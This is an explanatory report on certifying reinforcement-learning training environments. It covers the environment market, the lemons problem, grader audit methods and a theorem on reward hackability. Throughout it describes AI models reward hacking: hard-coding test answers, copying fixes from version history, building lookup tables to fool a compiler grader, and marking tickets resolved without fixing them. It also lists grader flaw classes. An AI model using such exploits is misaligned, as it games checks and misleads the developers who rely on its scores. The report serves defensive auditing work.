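# Independent certification of reinforcement learning training environments

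## Training environments and what a buyer cannot see

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A training environment is the software in which the model makes these attempts, such as a copy of a code repository, an imitation shopping site or a mock sales database. It comes with tasks and with programs that score the results. AI developers, or labs, build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. Under independent certification, a third party would examine an environment and vouch for its quality, as testing laboratories already do for electrical goods. The argument for certifying environments is that their worst defects tend to stay hidden until a model has trained on them.

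### One task, from prompt to reward

Suppose a vendor (a company that builds and sells training environments) starts from an open-source library for handling dates. An old version of the library rejected 29 February 2000. Its maintainers later fixed the bug and added three tests that the old code fails. The vendor restores the repository to its state just before the fix and packs it into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The container is the environment, and the task that goes with it consists of a prompt and a grader. In the prompt, the vendor tells the model that the library rejects a valid date and asks for a repair. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, scores the finished attempt by running the three new tests and forty older tests that the old code already passed. The reward is 1 if all 43 pass and 0 if any fails. The maintainers' fix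 serves as the reference solution (the "gold patch", in coding tasks), a known correct answer that the vendor can use to check the grader.

Automated pipelines produce such tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the reference solution was applied, every failing test passed afterwards, and no passing test broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained. The check establishes that an honest solution earns the reward, but not whether a dishonest one would too.

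In training, the model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and stops when it judges the work finished. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A lab runs many rollouts of the same task, perhaps 64, and compares them. GRPO, a common training algorithm, first subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 6 of 64 rollouts pass, the average is about 0.09. Each passing rollout then counts for +0.91 and each failing one for −0.09, before the algorithm rescales both. Training shifts the model toward what it did in the 6 passing rollouts and away from what it did in the other 58. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

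But perhaps only four of the six repaired the bug. In the fifth, the model read the tests and wrote code that returns the expected answer only for the dates in them. In the sixth, it found the later fix, which the vendor had left in the repository's version history, and copied it. Each of the six rollouts still counts for +0.91, because the calculation doesn't include how a rollout earned its reward. Earning the reward without doing what the task required is called reward hacking, and each way of doing it is an exploit. Training makes successful exploits more frequent by the same mechanism that makes skills more frequent.

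### Who buys, and at what price

Most training environments are traded privately. The fullest public account comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at vendors, leading labs and smaller new labs, published in early 2026 in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The sellers include startups that make only environments, data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing that used to supply mainly human-labelled examples, and software firms that help labs build environments around their own products. Labs also build environments in-house, partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They report that Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer, that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors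 but spends more, and that individual research teams drive purchases at Google DeepMind.

Interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software engineering task can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. A simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Such an imitation can host hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one. Contracts are commonly worth six or seven figures a quarter.

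A lab pays roughly four to five times the ordinary price for an exclusive sale, a contract that bars other labs from using the environment. Two founders independently gave that estimate, so it is a rough guide. It is also unclear how common exclusive sales are. Barber and Denain describe both exclusive and shared sales without giving proportions, and Kourabi and Patel report that most of the vendors they name sell exclusively.

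The interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first when asked what makes an environment good. One researcher called it the minimum, and another said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". They ranked it above difficulty, the other quality they discussed at length. This ranking makes sense because a lab can measure difficulty by running its own model. It wants the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time on a new task, and may retire the task once the rate reaches about 70%. Tasks of the wrong difficulty waste rollouts, but exploitable tasks do more harm because they teach the model the exploit. The loss also exceeds the purchase price, since the vendor Mechanize estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than the top of the usual price range. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking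 a grader against reward hacking takes a great many iterations.

Models have meanwhile become less likely to cheat. Barber and Denain already noted an improvement over the previous year, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This eases the problem somewhat but does not remove it, because a grader that rewards an exploit will reinforce it in any model that finds it during training. That a finished model rarely cheats is therefore weak evidence about an environment.

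### When a defect shows itself

A buyer can quickly notice some defects, such as a container that fails to start, code that throws errors, or a missing file, and return the environment. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, complained in a 2026 guest post for the newsletter Latent Space that people pitch what amounts to broken software as a training environment, with random crashes and outages under minimal load. Free public collections have similar defects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on training teams of AI agents in 147 environments, mentions one collection with empty problem statements and another in which 982 tasks lacked programs they needed.

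Finding other defects requires a test, but a simple one. One run can show whether the grader rejects the reference solution, and if it does, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. Running the same attempt twice can expose state left over from the first run. Auriel W lists this as a fault because the model then gets rewards or penalties for things it did not do in the current episode. She also describes silent timeouts, where a slow call returns a default value instead of an error, so the model learns that certain actions always succeed and never learns to retry.

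The stale cache she describes is a little harder to catch. A mock customer database for a sales agent returns data that is minutes old, but only under load. The agent acts sensibly on what it sees, receives a penalty, and learns to avoid the correct workflow. A buyer who runs one rollout at a time will miss the problem, but running several hundred at once will probably reveal it. As a rule of thumb, she recommends that the team repair the environment before blaming the model when more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment.

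Exploits are worse, because nothing crashes and the scores go up. In one of Auriel W's examples, a coding agent rewarded whenever the tests pass writes the expected outputs directly into its code. In another, a customer-support agent rewarded whenever a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved" learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. A careful reader of the customer-support grader could foresee this, since the code checks only the ticket's status. The coding grader looks reasonable when read, so finding its weakness takes a person or model trying hard to get around it. Often the model in training is the most persistent at this.

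The record of the *Avalon-M1* run supports this. The team audited its environments before training, then merged 305 further fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run. Sixty environments had leaked some form of the answer to the model, most often through feedback, metadata or error messages.

In one task, an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in its test programs so that memorised answers would fail. An agent ran an existing compiler over the public test programs, stored the outputs in a table, and indexed the table in a way that ignored names and spacing. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. A buyer who read the grader beforehand would have seen an anti-cheating measure and might well have counted it in the vendor's favour. However, the 305 fixes do not measure what a more determined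 audit would have missed, because some corrected ordinary software faults and others closed leaks that a known test would have caught.

Xiaomi reports a milder experience in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on its own models. AI agents searched the environments for exploits before training, and the team kept auditing rollouts afterwards because an improving model may find shortcuts that the screening missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the run. That low rate cannot be attributed to screening alone, because a second grader also cancelled the reward for every confirmed hack during training.

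Once someone has described an exploit, it is easy to look for elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* found that 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks Xiaomi released still had the finished implementation on the repository's main branch, where a single command would reveal it. But exploits nobody has thought of yet stay hidden. A few defects can also go unnoticed all through training. Auriel W mentions mock data that is far cleaner than real data, and buttons that exist in the environment but not in the product. A model can train smoothly on either and fail only when people start to use it.

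### Why careful vendors are underpaid

If buyers cannot tell good tasks from bad, they pay an average price, and the sellers of good ones bear the loss. If half the tasks on the market are worth $2,000 each to a lab and the other half are worthless, a lab that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $1,000 for any of them. A careful vendor whose sound tasks cost $1,200 to make must then leave the market or cut corners, which makes sound tasks scarcer and pushes the price down again. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show that this can stop all trade, even when every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In its example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, each owner knows their own car's quality and values the car at that figure, and buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth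 *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is then worth 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars sell at any price.

Environments fit this model imperfectly. A used car's owner knows its condition, but a vendor may honestly not know which of its graders a strong model could cheat, and it often has little view of what labs do with its product after the sale. The vendor does know how hard it looked for exploits, which the lab cannot see, so that effort is the better counterpart to Akerlof's hidden quality. A third party would have to look for exploits itself rather than just pass on what the vendor already knows.

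Labs also learn from their mistakes and can stop buying. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, because they let a disappointed buyer retaliate. His list also includes guarantees, licences and certificates of skill. But a company with a dozen staff and two customers can only build a brand slowly, and a lab that has paid for a bad batch has little reason to warn its rivals.

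### What a certifier would be

A certifier, which economists call a "certification intermediary", is an independent party that examines a product and reports on its quality to buyers. A certifier of training environments would examine a particular version of an environment against an announced standard and state the result in a form that a lab could rely on without taking part in the examination. The certifier's independence from both vendors and the labs that buy from them would need checking. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the vendor's backers included individuals who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

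Four neighbouring arrangements are easy to confuse with certification.

A vendor's own quality control can be very good. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a test that each task must pass before release. Honest solutions must score 1 and scripted cheats must score 0, with 40 such cheats across the released tasks. If someone later finds a hole in a task, the vendor adds a scripted cheat that exploits it and gives the task a new version number. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which came out of an audit of a public benchmark, contains 50 tasks that AI agents and human reviewers inspected, attacked and repaired. In both cases, though, the maker of the tasks also chose the attacks and decided when the tasks had passed.

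An acceptance test is an examination that the buying lab runs itself, like Xiaomi's screening. The open-source tool *rlenv_audit* offers a light version, in which a coding agent runs six checks on an environment and scores it out of 10. For one check, the agent writes about 20 sample answers, good and bad, and compares the rewards they receive with its own judgment. The results of acceptance tests normally stay with the lab that ran them, so the next buyer has to test the environment from scratch.

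A rating places products on a scale but does not guarantee that any of them meets a standard. Codesota's *Which environments still separate models* (2026) scored 12 environments by how widely they separate strong models from weak ones. An environment could score well on that measure and still contain exploits. Codesota also has a conflict of interest, since its *Terminal-Bench* page advertises private environments built to order.

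In software escrow, an agent holds a copy of the software and hands it over on an agreed event, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. The agent does not necessarily assess the software's quality.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no established independent certifier of training environments. The most developed proposal for checking them at scale comes from OpenEnv, a project that Hugging Face and Meta launched in October 2025 and whose hub holds more than 4,000 environments. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, says a useful environment must run at scale, be learnable, be secure, and not be prone to reward hacking. It lists eleven acceptance tests, of which ten cover how the software is packaged and delivered and one is a short training run to see whether a model learns. None of them tries to cheat a grader, although a rule against shipping version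 history would close one familiar leak. The checks would also not be independent, because OpenEnv would be checking its own catalogue.

Other efforts standardise how environments connect to training software. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) presents a common interface. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* makes more than 365,000 open environments available through another, and notes that every source collection came with its own grading scripts and failure modes. A common interface makes an environment easier to test but does not show that anyone has tested it.

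Outside researchers have audited public collections for exploits, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites one search that found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks hackable. On 14 November, in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) announced a plan to place staff inside Chinese labs to find and repair broken environments from domestic vendors, and to publish periodic reports on what goes wrong. The proposed work is closer to an acceptance test with outside help than to certification. An auditor working for a single lab under a confidentiality agreement would leave no public trace, so private audits by outsiders may be more common than the record suggests.

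## How an environment is audited

An auditor checks whether a training environment's grader rewards work that does not do the task (a false acceptance) or rejects work that does (a false rejection). In the date-library task, rewarding a model that hard-coded the answers for the tested dates is a false acceptance. If the three new tests also called a helper function by the name the maintainers gave it, every correct repair that used another name would be falsely rejected.

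Both faults weaken training. If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction *r* of correct ones, correct attempts earn an average reward of 1 − *r* and wrong ones earn *a*. Training learns from the difference, which shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *r*, or 0.7 if *a* is 10% and *r* is 20%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random errors mostly just slow learning, as this calculation suggests. Errors that the model can learn to cause are far more damaging, so they matter more than the overall error rate. In one experiment the survey describes, the grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word, and the trained model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

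Most published audits concern benchmarks, the public task sets that researchers use to measure models. Benchmarks have the same parts as training environments, so the same audit procedure applies to both. Defect rates may differ, however, and nobody has published comparable figures for the environments that labs buy.

### Mapping what the grader trusts

The auditor first lists what the model can read, change or reach over the network, and then what the grader uses to compute the reward. Problems are likely wherever the lists overlap. In the date-library task, the model could also read the version history, which contained the reference solution.

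*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that automates this work by taking a coding agent through three stages: reconnaissance, scanning for flaws, and building an exploit. During reconnaissance, the agent finds the scoring code and marks where it handles anything the model controls. The agent then compares these findings with eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents.

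| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model's changes can affect the score. |
| Answers shipped with the task | The model can reach the reference solution from where it works. |
| Running submitted code | The grader executes material that the model controls. |
| Steering a model judge | Text in the submission influences the model that grades it. |
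| Weak text matching | Expected words or patterns earn the reward without a correct answer. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks. |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the model could have altered. |
| Excessive permissions | The model has more access than the task requires. |

Simple search programs can find some of these flaws, such as a grader that executes submitted code. Finding flaws in scoring logic usually requires a reader who understands the task. Wang and colleagues also turned the classes of flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions that designers can use to check their own work.

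In ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. A flaw is not necessarily exploitable. Unneeded internet access, for instance, may do no harm unless the model can find something useful online.

### Running the reference solution

Before attacking the environment, the auditor submits the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. These checks are quick and need no judgment. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran both on all 642 tasks of a coding benchmark they had repaired.

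Tasks that worked at release can also stop working. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Twelve tasks had broken because something they depended on, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Cheaper AI models gave conflicting answers about which tasks had this problem, but rerunning the reference solutions exposed it every time.

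The same run shows how much time and memory an honest solution needs. Where the limits were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised them to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and grader had used. Otherwise a correct attempt could fail just because it ran out of memory.

### Searching for exploits

In BenchJack's third stage, the agent writes and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal attempt. These exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Most of them bypassed the tests through poor isolation or misplaced trust in output, so one exploit could work on nearly every task.

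Other exploits depend on gaps in a single task's tests, so the auditor has to attack tasks one at a time. Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes such an audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks based on real GitHub issues. The attacking model was given the issue, the tests and the opening lines of the correct fix, and was told not to copy the fix. It proposed up to three patches per task. Of the 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. Some of these worked only for the particular names or values in the tests.

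An attacker looks for shortcuts, so it can overlook a grader that is merely lenient. For scientific tasks, where the grader scores numbers, maps or tables, Rajan tested graders by spoiling the reference solution's output in known ways, such as rescaling it or adding noise. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output. An AI agent given an hour per task to find a way to cheat had finished four of those five tasks and scored zero on each.

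The auditor can also examine real rollouts, if they are available. During the *Avalon-M1* run, the team reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. It looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that some constant answer earned that score. It also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had produced.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses AI models to check transcripts of its own evaluations for cheating. The models became much more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with. CAISI started with criteria that flagged too much and later narrowed the criteria, because people can weed out false alarms but never see the cases the models miss.

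### Confirming that an exploit is wrong

A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text, ignoring spacing and comments. If the two differed, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. The program ran twice on the reference solution so Rajan could discard any input whose result differed between the two runs.

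This check cleared three of the 14 tasks, because every patch that passed on them was the correct fix. That left 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) with a confirmed exploit. A stronger attacker more than doubled that rate. When Rajan hid the correct fix from the stronger attacker, 31% of its supposed exploits that passed were that fix, compared with 4% when it could see the fix.

Many bugs have short fixes, so a model looking for the smallest patch that passes the tests will often find the correct one. The model may also remember the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes from memory. A certifier that counted every passing patch as an exploit would therefore fail sound tasks.

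Nor does different behaviour always mean wrong behaviour. On only four of the 49 tasks did an exploit differ from the reference solution on an input that the issue itself describes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, explain the difficulty with three nested sets. Let *T* be the behaviour the tests check, *P* the behaviour the instructions require, and *G* everything the reference solution does. In a well-formed task,

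*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*.

An exploit gets something wrong inside *P* but outside *T*, so no test catches it. But *G* also includes incidental choices that the instructions leave open, such as the wording of an error message, so a test written from the reference solution alone can penalize an attempt for choosing differently. Yao and colleagues therefore count a test against an attempt only if it checks something the instructions require, the reference solution passes it, and the attempt fails it.

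By this rule, they rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks. On DeepSWE, one of the five, they rejected 43.5%. Rajan examined other passing attempts on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong.

The audits used different models and attempts, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the standard of proof. In Rajan's sample, 542 attempts, or about 40%, differed from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Almost all of them were excluded once a series of AI reviewers had to agree that the difference was a real error. Two audits that both run the code can therefore report rates nearly fifty times apart, and a buyer cannot interpret either rate without knowing what the auditor counted as wrong.

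### Wrong fixes in released training data

The same check works on data that has already trained a model. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, was released with 5,016 recorded rollouts that had been used to train an open coding agent. Each rollout was kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan set aside patches identical to the correct fix, took one rollout per task from 12 code repositories, and ran 873 of the remaining patches beside the correct fix.

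Of the 873 fixes, 530 behaved differently on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong (6.9% of all 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from part of a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded.

A second AI reviewer, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases, and the reviewers all came from one family of models, so they may make the same mistakes. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the instructions more closely than the reference solution did, so the reference solution can be at fault too. Rajan found lower rates of wrong fixes in two other public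 training sets, 5.4% and 2.3%.

It is unclear how much harm these wrong fixes do. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. Scattered wrong fixes may teach a model little, because each is wrong in its own way, whereas a model can learn and reuse an exploit that works on hundreds of tasks. A certifier should therefore report both how many tasks can be exploited and how many tasks each exploit works on.

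### Repairing the grader

The usual way to close an exploit is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had a model write such tests and ran each of them on the reference solution. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, including one that asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding these tests would have made the environment reject correct solutions instead of accepting incorrect ones.

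Asking another model whether a test blocks an exploit is a poor substitute for running the test. In this audit, the judge model gave 92 "blocks" verdicts. Running the tests could check 61 of them, and only 31 were correct. After Rajan discarded tests that failed on the reference solution, 16 of the 42 checkable verdicts were still wrong. In one run, the judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

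Rajan's own software also had faults. A later run had overwritten a file of exploits, so some repairs targeted the wrong exploits. Another script dropped the parts of a patch that did not fit and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message, and only the execution checks revealed them. A certifier would need to test its own tools in the same way. The extended audit shows that automated repair can work when running the code determines whether a repair is accepted. Of 324 wrong fixes now confirmed in the SWE-smith data, 290 have a new test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails.

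Blocking one exploit can leave others open. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeating the patching and attacks on those four cut the share from near 100% to under 10%, and two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, reached zero within three rounds.

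The other benchmarks had flaws in their basic design, such as running the model and the grader in the same process, and a small patch can't fix them. The results for the four are also somewhat flattering, because those benchmarks had responded best to the first patch. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more.

### Checking that honest solutions pass

After the repair, the auditor has to confirm that honest solutions still earn the reward, because a grader that rejected everything would also have no exploits. Rerunning the reference solution is necessary but not enough, since many tests were written with that solution in mind.

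OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because these were the hardest tasks for the model, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. In one task, the tests imported a function whose name did not appear in the instructions, so a solution that used another name failed. In another, the instructions described one bug but the tests covered three, because the original programmers had fixed all three together.

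Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and exploit testing before its release. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Outside changes had broken 12 tasks, 16 had instructions that didn't match the grader, and 8 had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

In the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the tested agents' average success rate on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mostly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. On one task, the rate rose from 5% to 80% after only the tests were changed. In training, the old grader for that task would have penalised most correct attempts and rewarded the few that happened to meet its unstated requirement.

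When instructions and tests conflict, the auditor has to decide which to change. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the test. In an earlier repair of the same benchmark, the Chinese lab Z.ai added the test's requirement to the instructions, which can give away part of the solution. The engineers working with Dan and colleagues also edited instructions, but only to state what the software should do, not how to write it. They discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

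Dan and colleagues then gave each revised instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is the most direct evidence in any of these audits that honest work can pass, although it covers only one solution per task. The project repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan later found exploits on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set. Some exploits were to be expected, because the engineers had not set out to write new tests, and clearer instructions do not stop a model that ignores them.

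Auditors also disagree about which tasks are defective. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two audits of the original version of this benchmark, one by an automated pipeline and one by a group of software engineers. The pipeline marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 34.1%. The engineers were more than twice as likely to pick weak tests, the defect that lets exploits through, as the main problem.

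The automated review of Terminal-Bench flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair, which gave it a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Those figures may be too high, because the review had helped to choose the 28. On 34 tasks from another collection, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the automated review's 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, including an incorrect reference answer and a grader whose verdict could change from run to run.

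### Why a weighted score makes a poor pass mark

It is tempting to combine all these results into one number. Rajan used the score

*Q* = 0.35*V* + 0.30(1 − *H*) + 0.20*F* + 0.15*D*.

*V* measures how well the grader separates good patches from bad ones, and *H* is the share of exploits that pass. *F* measures how well a model judge agrees with execution, and *D* measures how useful the task is for training different models. Tasks scoring above 0.70 were kept, those from 0.40 to 0.70 were sent for repair, and those below 0.40 were dropped.

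This score is flawed as a pass mark because good results on the other measures can make up for exploits. If nine in ten exploits pass but the other three measures are perfect, the score is 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.73, and the task is kept. In practice *V* would probably be lower for such a task, but the formula does not guarantee it. *F* partly measures the judge, so a bad judge can lower the score of a good task. *D* changes as models improve, even if the environment does not.

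The audit's results support this. Of the 11 tasks with confirmed exploits, only eight fell in the repair range. Only one task was dropped based on its score, so at least two tasks with known exploits must have been kept without repair. In the run where execution confirmed one of eight repairs, the score rose above 0.70 for 10 of the 11 tasks under repair.

Rajan used the score only to choose which tasks to repair, and rough weights do little harm there. A certifier would do better to set a separate minimum for each measure, so that a task with a confirmed exploit fails regardless of its other scores.

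### Where execution cannot settle the question

Code suits this kind of audit because the auditor can run an attempt alongside the reference solution and compare the two. Parts of mathematics suit it too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes model-written programs that check proposed counterexamples to theorems. One of the researchers judged a sample of the programs' results by hand and found that 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections were correct.

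Graders that compare a final answer with an answer key are less dependable, and their most common error is rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers which found that 38.5% were correct, and had often been rejected because of differences in notation or formatting. A formal proof checker can establish that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

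Imitation websites and office software are harder to audit. The auditor can inspect the database after an attempt but has to decide which parts of it matter. A grader may check that the model deleted the right record but not whether it deleted others. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) identifies graders that ignore such side effects. Model judges are not much help. In one test the paper cites, even the best judge at detecting side effects identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 affected runs.

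*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that, on synthetic websites, fixed rules rarely raised false alarms but missed many defects. A single reading by a model caught more defects but also led to more repairs of things that were not broken.

Essays and other open-ended writing have no reference solution to run, and two good answers may have almost nothing in common. A model usually scores the text against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The automated auditing tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) excludes open-ended conversation and interactive tasks that have no fixed check.

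An auditor can submit deliberately bad answers to see whether a model judge rewards them, and Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve responses with almost no content. The judge may also be wrong about ordinary answers. Even on mathematics problems with known solutions, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models' combined votes were worth about two independent ones. A certifier auditing a rubric-graded environment would have to pay people to grade a sample of the answers, then report how often those people agreed with the grader and with one another.

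## Why an audit result depends on the attacker and the budget

Finding an exploit proves that the grader is faulty, but finding none proves much less, because either the tests were sound or the attacker wasn't good enough. Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan then ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on the same tasks, with the same tests and prompt, and it found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 of them, an average of 57.8%.

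The three runs broke similar numbers of tasks, but not all the same ones. Together they broke 35 of the 49 (71%), so each run missed six or seven tasks that another run of the same model had broken. The result also depended on the information in the prompt. When Rajan removed the opening lines of the correct fix, the average share of tasks broken fell to 32.0%. If we count only exploits that misbehave on an input the issue describes, the older model broke 8.2% of the tasks and the newer one 21.8%.

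Some tasks look sound only because they are too hard for the attacker. Sonnet 5.5 produced a passing patch on 39 of the 49 tasks, and 35 of those 39 had an exploit. It never passed the tests on the other ten, honestly or by cheating, so its failure to cheat there is weak evidence that those tests are sound. A more capable model might solve those tasks and also find ways to cheat on them.

Hackability therefore depends on both the grader and the attacker. It is how easily a stated attacker with a stated attack budget can find an exploit in a task. The attack budget consists of the model, number of attempts, tools, information and computing power used in the search.

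### Why no certifier can promise an unhackable grader

One might hope to avoid this by certifying that a grader has no exploits for anyone to find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible. Their theorem concerns policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training replaces one policy with another that earns more reward. Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards, the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and the proxy, which the training uses. Write *J*(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

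*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) and *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π).

A move from π to π′ would look like progress during training but would make the model worse at the task.

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs among the eight possible combinations of rooms, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless.

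That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the second proxy and has a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 from the proxy and has a true reward of 0.5. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

The theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or if both rank all the policies in the same order. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which it increases in the space of those frequencies.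 If the two directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other, and an open set always allows that change. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because they too contain an open set.

For a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. The original result omitted this condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added it.

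Suppose a pass-or-fail grader accepts every correct attempt and also one kind of wrong attempt. A policy that is right 50% of the time and otherwise fails scores 0.5, as it should. A policy that is right 40% of the time and cheats 30% of the time scores 0.7 when it should score 0.4, so the grader ranks the less accurate policy higher. One kind of accepted cheat is enough to make the grader hackable in this sense, however hard it is to find. A certifier could rule this out only by knowing that the grader accepts no wrong attempts, which nobody can know for a suite of 43 tests on a date library.

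The theorem does not imply that any particular model will find the cheat, as Skalse and colleagues stress. They also concede that their definition of hackability may be too strict. For instance, a proxy can count as hackable because it undervalues some good behaviour, even if training would never come across that behaviour. The theorem also assumes a finite environment. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be able to reach only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset need not contain an open set. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, the paper gives one example where an unhackable proxy exists and one where it doesn't. A certifier should therefore not claim that a grader is unhackable, but it can still measure how often a given attacker succeeds.

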